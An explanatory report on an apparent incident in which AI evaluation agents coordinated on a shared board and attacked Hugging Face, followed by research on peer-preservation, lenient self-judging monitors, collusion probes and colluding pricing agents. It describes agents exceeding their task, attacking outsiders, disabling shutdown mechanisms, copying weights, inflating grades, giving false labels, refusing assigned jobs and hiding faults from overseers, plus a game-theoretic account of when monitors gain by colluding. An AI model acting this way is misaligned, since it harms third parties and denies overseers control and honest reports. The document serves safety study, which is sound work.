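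Recruiters also pressed agents to keep their promises. One agent, KAM1196A, had agreed to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score to lose because it was poisoned, and that the result would save hundreds. It added, "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to go ahead, but METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

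An agent that counts everyone's success equally may think it worthwhile to give up its own chance of passing. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes in exchange for the agent's 0.05. Poisoned agents thought their own chances were even lower, so they were the easiest to recruit, much as a job offer lowered the threshold for OpenAI's staff. But the recruiters' main argument was false, because a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting its flag. The volunteers therefore had far more to lose than they thought.

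At least one agent put itself ahead of the group. The agent that invented a way to learn about the scorer after submission prepared an ambitious version to run on itself. It removed that version minutes before submitting, after estimating that it might add more than 20 per cent to its risk of failing.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a file that belonged to one agent disappeared and the owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

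In other cases the rules did little to constrain the agents. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, then took their silence as consent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another agent complained that a peer's programs were blocking its work and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who they were. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

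### Why agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. Some agents hoped the company's private data would include records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. The busiest hour for joining was on the morning of 11 July. METR had AI models sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around then, and an agent could have more than one reason.

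| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

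Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. In the later analysis, the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, surprisingly few for a group that asked its members to sacrifice themselves. But an agent that learned how the scorer worked would help everyone by posting what it found, so it had little need to choose between its own interest and the group's. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, and it did not notice any trying to use others' work without contributing.

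Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, most within hours of the first confirmed success. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This sounds like an agent reaching its threshold in Granovetter's model, in which each individual joins once enough others have.

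A simpler explanation is that the agents reached the same decision without influencing each other. About 95 per cent of them were copies of the same internal research model, and copies with the same problem and the same news may decide alike. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving fresh copies the news of the breakthrough and varying how many peers seemed to be taking part. METR could not do this because OpenAI had locked the model away.

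In some cases, one agent did influence another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought it should not harm them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that saw what another agent was doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", but does not say how many refused. Agents also used the board to restrain each other. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but worried that this might be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the one that had found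 the credentials used in the attack, so it objected to deceiving a person while helping to break into a company.

### Nobody told a human

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One came across exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another considered notifying someone but concluded that there was "No user" to notify. Agents that saw no way to report did not look for one.

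Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One found a private key in some logs, where another agent had presumably exposed it, and asked the board for urgent containment. The board was a poor authority to ask, since its members had probably caused the problem. But within the test, it had many of the features of an authority. It assigned work, settled disputes and had precedents, and it usually answered within minutes, while the humans were silent. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which could have led these agents to treat their peers' messages as instructions.

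Even an AI model helping with the investigation accepted the board's authority. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model suggested that this might be less worrying than it looked, partly because the agent had the board's approval.

A large group of AI agents is more likely to keep a secret if its members are copies of one model, because whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the rest quiet too. A secret shared by 1,200 people, by contrast, would almost certainly get out. If each person had even a 1 per cent chance of telling someone, independently of the others, the chance of nobody telling would be about 1 in 170,000. Harrison likewise thought that large groups of Soviet fraudsters were hard to hold together. An overseer that relies on the occasional dissenter would therefore get more protection from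 adding a few different models than from adding another thousand copies.

### Which overseer they acted against

The scorer was an overseer because it evaluated the agents' work for OpenAI. The agents worked together to make it score them on false information, which makes them a coalition against it. The check they worked hardest to defeat did not exist, and they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

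The evidence that the agents worked against OpenAI's staff, who were also overseers, is weaker. The agents often discussed how to get past automated checks but rarely wrote about avoiding people. The clearest examples METR found, such as the harmless-sounding description on the malicious code, were aimed at Hugging Face and other outsiders. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. By cooperating, the agents did frustrate the staff's decision that they should work alone, but this seems to have been mostly a by-product of trying to pass the test.

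It is doubtful that the agents colluded, because collusion has to be hidden from the principal and they posted in abbreviated but readable English on a service that OpenAI ran. They also talked one another into ending their runs early, rather than trying to protect each other's existence as models do in peer-preservation experiments.

The staff had some warning but did not judge it serious enough to act on, and the agents did not need to win any of them over. An internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a further incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or how significant the communication was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the tests restarted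 on 7 July.

### An investigation done largely by AI

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their agreed scope excluded several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR had argued before this investigation that outsiders need to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case, METR could do neither for the main model.

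OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It also acknowledges that it considered how to keep companies willing to invite investigators in when writing the report, though it stands by its findings.

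The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Copies of the model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

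The investigators' data probably covers nearly all the participants, because they traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their collection. The counts of motives are less certain, because nobody had time to inspect them closely. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least certain, because deception is what a reviewer that sympathises with the agents is most likely to miss. An agent may also have had reasons that it never wrote down.

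### OpenAI's explanation and a second board

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and names four causes: the agents cheated to earn a good score, would not give up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. It believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. In rare cases, agents without permission to communicate found ways to do so, and training then reinforced the habit. The more serious forms became more common during one training run.

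OpenAI shut down the research model and put its largest planned training run of this type on hold. AI monitors now read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in this kind of training or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

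OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident. The alert in June also shows that detection alone is not enough. The 30-minute rule is a direct response to that problem, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

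Agents had also organised elsewhere, even if the attack on Hugging Face was, as OpenAI describes it, an outlier that required a rare combination of events. On 4 September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki. They used about 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), though one agent may have used several. The agents were using the web to answer timed questions, and they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Most of this happened in May and June, before the attack, and the researchers think a separate group of agents was responsible. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers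 soon found more such sites.

The wiki is evidence against the idea that agents organise only when they face impossible hacking tasks. It is also a clearer example of agents working against a human decision. When the site's administrator began deleting their pages, one agent noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup designed to last longer. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators. But the researchers had only the posts, not the agents' chain of thought, so they could not tell whether the agents saw the administrator as someone to outwit or as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

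## AI monitors that go easy on the systems they judge

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to rely more on AI monitors. Such a monitor may underreport a fault because it is protecting the system it judges, because it is lenient towards work it produced itself, or because it doesn't see the fault at all. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a developer has to know which one it is dealing with.

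### Protection, leniency and blindness

The explanation for leniency that needs the fewest assumptions is that the monitor doesn't notice the failure. *OSReward* (2026) tests AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. A large group of them accepted almost everything, including failures. In every family of models, the most common mistake was to pass an unfinished task, and the verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. An agent that failed but reported success could therefore pass even if the judge had no inclination to favor it.

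When a monitor passes a dangerous piece of code, the verdict alone does not show why. The developer can test possible explanations by presenting the same code again and changing one circumstance at a time. Each change below should make the monitor report the fault if the explanation beside it is right, and otherwise make little difference.

| Why the monitor passed the code | What the developer changes |
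|---|---|
| It protects the other system | Reverses the consequence, so that a bad verdict helps that system |
| It is lenient towards its own output | Moves the code out of the conversation in which the monitor wrote it |
| It does not see the fault | Points out the fault or supplies clearer evidence |

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer has to compare rates over many runs. The explanations can also combine. For example, a monitor that is reluctant to condemn a system may look less hard for its faults.

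### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave AI models routine jobs at a fictional company to test whether they would protect other AI agents. A model might have to grade another agent's answers, or clear files off a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a model. If it did the job properly, the other agent would face shutdown or deletion. The researchers did not instruct the model to prevent this. They use the term "peer-preservation" for cases where a model disobeys its instructions in order to protect the other agent from shutdown or deletion.

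The model learned about its peer from a record of their past work together, which included a trust score out of 10. A good peer had cooperated and scored 9.5, a neutral peer had a mixed history and scored 5.2, and a bad peer had been uncooperative and scored 2.1. Two of the six scenarios gave the model a chance to inflate the peer's grade, and two gave it a chance to save the peer's weights on another server. One tested whether the model would switch off the shutdown mechanism, and one tested whether it followed instructions only when it believed people were watching.

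All eight models showed some peer-preservation: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They protected good peers most, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. These are the most striking figures, and the models misbehaved less often across all the scenarios.

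A model that grades everyone generously would look protective, so the rates for inflated grades are differences from a baseline. The rates for disabling a shutdown and copying weights are raw shares of runs, which makes the comparison between good and bad peers more informative than either figure alone. The job was the same in both cases, and a model that merely failed to notice faults would have no reason to miss more of them in a peer it had got on well with. GPT-5.2 was also one of the few strict judges in *OSReward*, so general leniency is unlikely to explain its behaviour towards peers.

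Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the job openly. Kahn reports that it called the shutdown "unethical", argued that its peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of going ahead. The overseer can see a refusal like this, as with the contractors who wouldn't drain the tank, and can give the job to someone else, but an inflated grade is as hard to notice as the inspector's false record.

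### Similar protection for a human employee

In September 2026 other researchers repeated the core experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer condition. In most scenarios they also found that models protected better peers more, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results from those it had published when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model since the first experiments, so the 99.7 per cent figure may no longer describe it.

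Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more often when it reasoned for longer, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did so less often. In nearly all the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification, so it probably had not simply misunderstood them.

The replication's most informative test kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low grade. Across the four models in this test, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI.

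If the models were loyal to AI systems in particular, they should have protected the AI more. The result fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, perhaps because the models apply what they learned in safety training too broadly. A monitor loyal to other AIs might side with them against people, while one reluctant to harm any colleague might be just as reluctant to report a human embezzler.

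The test does not rule out a modest preference for AI, because with 50 runs on each side and rates near one half, a single comparison could show a difference of almost 20 percentage points by chance. The researchers also told the model about its past relationship in only one way, through a memory summary that it retrieved before starting work.

*SurvAIval* (2026) compares four pairs of scenarios that differ only in who or what a decision would harm. In two pairs, agents resisted more when the harm fell on themselves. In the other two, harm to other people increased resistance, and agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves. An agent may resist a tool's removal only to keep its work going, so apparent loyalty to a peer could have a similarly practical cause.

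The replication also found that smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally showed more peer-preservation, though the rates did not fall steadily with size. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate barely changed over three stages of training, but the model copied weights less often and more often behaved differently when unwatched. A developer that tracked only weight copying would have concluded that training had solved most of the problem.

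### How a peer changes a model's view of its own shutdown

A peer's presence can also make a model more likely to resist its own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of runs with a peer present and 1 per cent without one.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, examined this effect in a staged experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model faced three shutdown decisions: one about itself with no peer mentioned, one about itself with a peer in the background, and one about the peer. Adding the peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 per cent. Yang sorts the models' responses into strategic evasion of the decision, open refusal on principle, and full compliance.

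One possible reason is concern for the peer. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would make its peer "lose its partner". Another is that any mention of a relationship makes the task read like a story about colleagues in danger. Replacing the peer with a human partner, or with an AI the model had never worked with, would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer that tested GPT-4o only without a peer would have seen a rate of 1 per cent and badly misjudged how it behaves with one.

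### When the judge knows what its verdict will do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reversed the consequence of a verdict while keeping everything else the same. AI judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others concerned mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

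In the standard version, the judge was told that its developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour, so an honest label would help to remove the refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of its 90 answers. In the reversed version, where the "compliant" label would lead to that training instead, it was wrong in 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

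The judges saw the same refusals in both versions, so a failure to detect them cannot explain such a drop. Leniency towards their own output cannot explain it either, because each transcript had the same author in both versions. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused, then gave the opposite label because of what an honest label would lead to. But they seem to have been protecting a kind of behaviour they approved of rather than the survival of the model that showed it.

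When no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview was still wrong in 27.8 per cent of its answers. In the examples that Lynch and colleagues inspected, the judges tended to argue that refusing a harmful order was a way of complying with higher rules. Under a stricter definition, the rate of wrong labels in the standard version fell to 6.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and to between 6.7 and 23.3 per cent for the other Claude judges. Many of the remaining answers contained no valid label, mostly because the judge declined to give one. When the judges had an official option to decline, the Claude judges used it in most of their answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7 per cent of its answers.

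Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, from 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This does not mean they are safer judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and did not search equally for issues that might sway the other models.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found a smaller effect in three older models that judged whether answers were safe. Before judging, the models were told that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wide release. On average, each message lowered the share of answers judged unsafe by about 3 percentage points. The largest fall on the safety tests was for borderline answers, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, when the message was about release.

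The judges became more lenient even when the model faced no punishment. That counts against the explanation that they were only protecting it from harm, although a judge that favoured the model might also try to get it released. The experiment had no version in which an "unsafe" verdict helped the model, and none that added an irrelevant sentence, so it cannot show whether the judges responded to the consequence for the model or to any mention of high stakes.

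The effect was also less consistent than one would expect from the average. Of 72 comparisons on the two safety tests, 46 showed more leniency, 10 showed no change and 16 showed more strictness. On one test, 30 of 36 comparisons showed more leniency, while on the other 16 of 36 did and 13 showed more strictness.

Reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal this kind of influence. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search on 4,560 reasoning texts from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, and found no mention of the consequences. The Claude judges, however, often discussed them at length.

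### How much the staged scenarios prove

All of these experiments use invented situations, and those of Potter and colleagues give the model especially obvious cues. A real monitor may have no trust score to read and may not know that a low grade means shutdown. The researchers also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights there too. The behaviour therefore does not depend on special laboratory software, but the scenarios were still fictional.

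Prompt wording is another concern. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that much of the scheming in earlier experiments, where models tried to save themselves, came from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost vanished without those prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the higher rates of preservation for good peers suggest that a record of a trusted partnership still acts as a hint.

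The models may also be role-playing, which the researchers list as a possible cause. They have learned from many stories, and a loyal colleague who saves a friend is a familiar character. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of a research centre involved in the work, calls peer-preservation "purely" a descriptive label that implies no consciousness or genuine intent. Role-play could still do harm, because disabling a shutdown switch has the same effect whatever the reason. But the behaviour would then depend heavily on how closely a real task resembles such a story, so laboratory rates would be a poor forecast of rates in real use.

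Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the grades and identified the refusals, and it could have made the same kinds of mistakes as any other AI judge. The replication team checked 50 transcripts by hand. The highest rates do not depend on this grader, because the researchers counted disabled shutdowns and copied weights directly from the models' recorded actions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, or may do what it thinks the testers want. There is little evidence on which of these happens. Lynch and colleagues studied a separate scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the other 8. Those numbers are too small to show a difference, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

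The evidence that models sometimes protect a peer is fairly strong, since two teams observed it and the models' relationship with the peer affected how often they did it. The evidence gives little indication of how often a working monitor would do the same.

### Judging one's own work

A monitor can go easy on its own work even when neither it nor a peer is under threat. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes an experiment in which researchers forced models to click a phishing link. The models then rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

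In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a fix for a software bug and then rated how likely the fix was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same answer, in its next answer, or in a new conversation that presented the code as supplied by the user. Software tests showed which fixes worked.

A useful monitor gives working fixes higher ratings than broken ones. When GPT-5 rated its own code fixes in a fresh conversation, it scored the working fix above the broken one in 99 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. This fell to 92 per cent when it gave the rating in its next answer after writing the fix, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the fix in the same answer. Its ratings rose mainly for the broken fixes, where leniency does the most damage.

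Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Models occasionally became much harsher about their own actions, but five to ten times less often than they became much more lenient. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code with a security flaw.

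Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on how leniently it judged that code. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code earlier in the same conversation, and it often disappeared when that code was replaced with another model's. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend a course of action because they have already committed to it. Letting the models reason more did not reliably reduce it.

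This can mislead developers who test their monitors on a fixed set of examples. Other models or people usually wrote those examples, so the test doesn't show how the monitor judges its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, it ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly, even when the code was placed where its own earlier answer would have been. A developer who expected the same accuracy from GPT-5 checking its own fixes would be badly wrong. Testing in a fresh conversation is also misleading if the monitor will later judge its work in the same conversation that produced it.

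A fairly simple remedy is for the developer to move the work to a fresh conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more compute, since the model has to process the material again. The developer also has to do this in actual use, not only in the test.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference is not always a bias. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model rate the same code in different settings. Judges also don't always favour models from their own family. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a large Qwen model judging text by a smaller Qwen model scored 0.840 on one task, compared with 0.857 for a DeepSeek model. The large Qwen model, which had not written the text itself, gained no advantage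 from being in the same family.

When a model is lenient towards its own work, it can look like collusion, especially if many copies of the model are checking each other. But Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A developer who catches a monitor approving its own bad code therefore has a problem to fix, but can't conclude from this alone that the models are colluding.

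### Detectors that mistake cooperation for collusion

A developer might try to detect collusion by using probes, small programs that learn to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Published probes appeared to separate colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that the probes mostly recognised agents that had been told to collude, whether or not those agents did so.

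In the main experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a case in public and then voted. Some agents received secret instructions to push the group towards the wrong option. Others received the same instructions but declined to follow them, and still others had a private channel and used it to coordinate honestly. Earlier tests had left out the agents that declined, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction.

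Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt one published detector, AcMAS, and recorded how often it flagged each kind of agent.

| Kind of agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluded | 88% |
| Received the instruction to collude and declined | 85% |
| Coordinated honestly in private | 76% |
| Had no special instructions | 19% |

Suppose 100 agents coordinate in private, 10 to collude and 90 for honest reasons. At these rates, the detector would flag about 9 colluders and 68 honest agents, so almost nine alarms in ten would be false. If the agents were AI monitors sharing notes on a difficult case, a developer who acted on the alarms would break up useful cooperation and punish monitors that had refused to collude.

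Earlier results also looked better than they should have because detection was tested after the vote. A rule that only checked who had voted for the wrong option could then identify successful collusion almost perfectly, but it detected nothing before the vote. Reading the public discussion was not enough either, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued openly for the wrong option before the vote.

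A probe can partly detect an agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish those that did from those that didn't. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of honest discussions, the best version caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. Its worst false alarms were still for agents that coordinated honestly, because it was partly detecting private agreement rather than hidden intent.

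These results come mainly from one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, and from agents that researchers instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman also tried their strongest probe, without retraining, on recorded cases in which agents had colluded openly without being told to. The probe did no better than chance. A simple program that counted words did well because those agents discussed their plans in plain words.

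## Whether more capable AI monitors would collude

Most of the leniency researchers have found in AI monitors can occur without any agreement between them. More capable monitors might be able to reach agreements, and developers will depend on them most for work that people can no longer check. Two well-known arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether relying on them this way is safe.

### Two opposed arguments

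In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that more capable AI monitors would collude. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. Without needing to know what the checker wants, the designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. The checker verifies the commitment and approves a design that is fatal to humanity.

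The argument has four premises:

1. Each AI would get more of what it wants by cooperating with the other AIs than by serving people.
2. Each AI can predict how the others will decide, by reasoning about their code.
3. Each AI can make promises that the others can verify.
4. People cannot reason reliably about such code, so they cannot join the bargain.

Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably act as one. If so, using even twenty such AIs as monitors would not make a developer any safer.

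Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published the opposing argument in a 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He restated it in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He had the idea by about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. Drexler accepts that each system might be untrustworthy, and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish one. His premises are:

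1. Collusion becomes harder when there are many systems, when they differ in goals and history, and when one defector can ruin the plan. It also becomes harder when they can barely communicate, make each decision only once, and know little about their situation.
2. Developers can create these conditions.
3. Developers have other reasons to create them, since varied critics find more mistakes.

Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to every group of sufficiently intelligent AIs, whereas Drexler needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion. A case of colluding monitors therefore refutes Drexler only if his conditions were in place. But developers are protected only if they build such an arrangement.

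### Copies and the prisoner's dilemma

An invented example shows why the monitors' similarity matters. Two monitors check code that contains a hidden fault, and both prefer that it get through. Each can report the fault or keep quiet. The table gives each outcome's value to monitor A, then to monitor B.

| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A reports | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

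If neither monitor reports the fault, it gets through. If only one reports it, the developer gives that monitor more work and withdraws the other. If both report it, both stay in use but neither gets more work.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps quiet, A gets 4 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. A therefore does better by reporting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both report, although each would do better if both kept quiet, so the developer gets honest reports even though neither monitor is loyal.

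Repeated rounds can remove the incentive to report. Suppose each monitor stays silent until the other reports, and then reports every time. A monitor that reports today gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing by reporting if the chance of another round with the same partner is at least one in three. With Drexler's one-off decisions, a monitor could not punish its partner later for reporting.

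Copies of one model may collude without the threat. Two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness will give the same answer without communicating. Only two outcomes in the table are then possible: both keep quiet and get 3, or both report and get 1. A model that takes this into account will keep quiet.

But a model might treat its partner's choice as already fixed. It would then reason as in the ordinary dilemma and report, and so would its copy. Philosophers have long disagreed about which way of reasoning is rational. Being copies makes the two models choose alike, but they could both collude or both report.

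Real copies match imperfectly, because developers usually add some randomness to a model's answers and may show each copy different material. Let *q* be the probability that the other monitor makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. For a monitor that counts this match as a reason,

value of silence = 3*q*

value of reporting = *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*.

Silence is better when *q* is above two thirds. If the developer raises the value of reporting alone from 4 to 6, that threshold rises to three quarters. With exact copies, no reward for reporting alone is large enough, because neither copy ever does so. The developer would have to make reporting worth more than 3 when both copies report.

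Different models might also become more alike as they improve. *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* argues that poor reasoners go wrong in different ways, while good reasoners converge because each situation and set of goals has a best action. This would help monitors predict each other. However, good reasoners with different goals or information can have different best actions, and a monitor that predicts its partner well may predict that the partner will report.

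### AI agents in markets

Much of the current evidence about AIs cooperating at someone else's expense comes from simulated markets, where customers lose out. In a typical experiment, two agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds and see each other's past prices.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which telling the agents that the government was monitoring them made little difference. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model played 300 rounds of a pricing game, with 20 runs for each set of instructions. Each unit cost $1 to make. The price would be $1.47 under full competition, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.93. "Profit gain" is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the single owner's level.

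| Instructions to both agents | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| The same, and the government is monitoring your behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| The same, and the government is monitoring your thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| The same, and the government is monitoring both | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.78 | 0.61 |

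The paper describes the effect of the monitoring messages as marginal. The fall from 0.44 to 0.28 is more than a third, but it could be due to chance because results varied so much between runs. In another version, where the instructions hinted that cooperation was profitable, adding that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts raised the profit gain from 0.32 to 0.62.

The instruction to avoid collusion hurt customers by raising the average price to $1.90. Profits fell, but only because the agents set prices badly. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a profit gain of 0.20 by default and 0.00 when the researchers told it to avoid collusion. The more capable model was therefore easier to keep competitive in this game, although the researchers did not report giving it the monitoring messages.

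An AI overseer with the power to fine the firms did little better than a warning. The researchers used the same small model as the overseer and told it to keep fines low, and it took about 4 per cent of profits. The profit gain was 0.39 with the overseer and 0.44 without it. Because the overseer was weak, the test provides little evidence about what heavy fines would do.

Other experiments suggest that changing the incentives works better than issuing warnings. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. A rule that deducted expected damages from profits brought them close to that level, and adding a new competitor that priced at random had the largest effect. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they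 could message each other. Regulatory oversight did reduce collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

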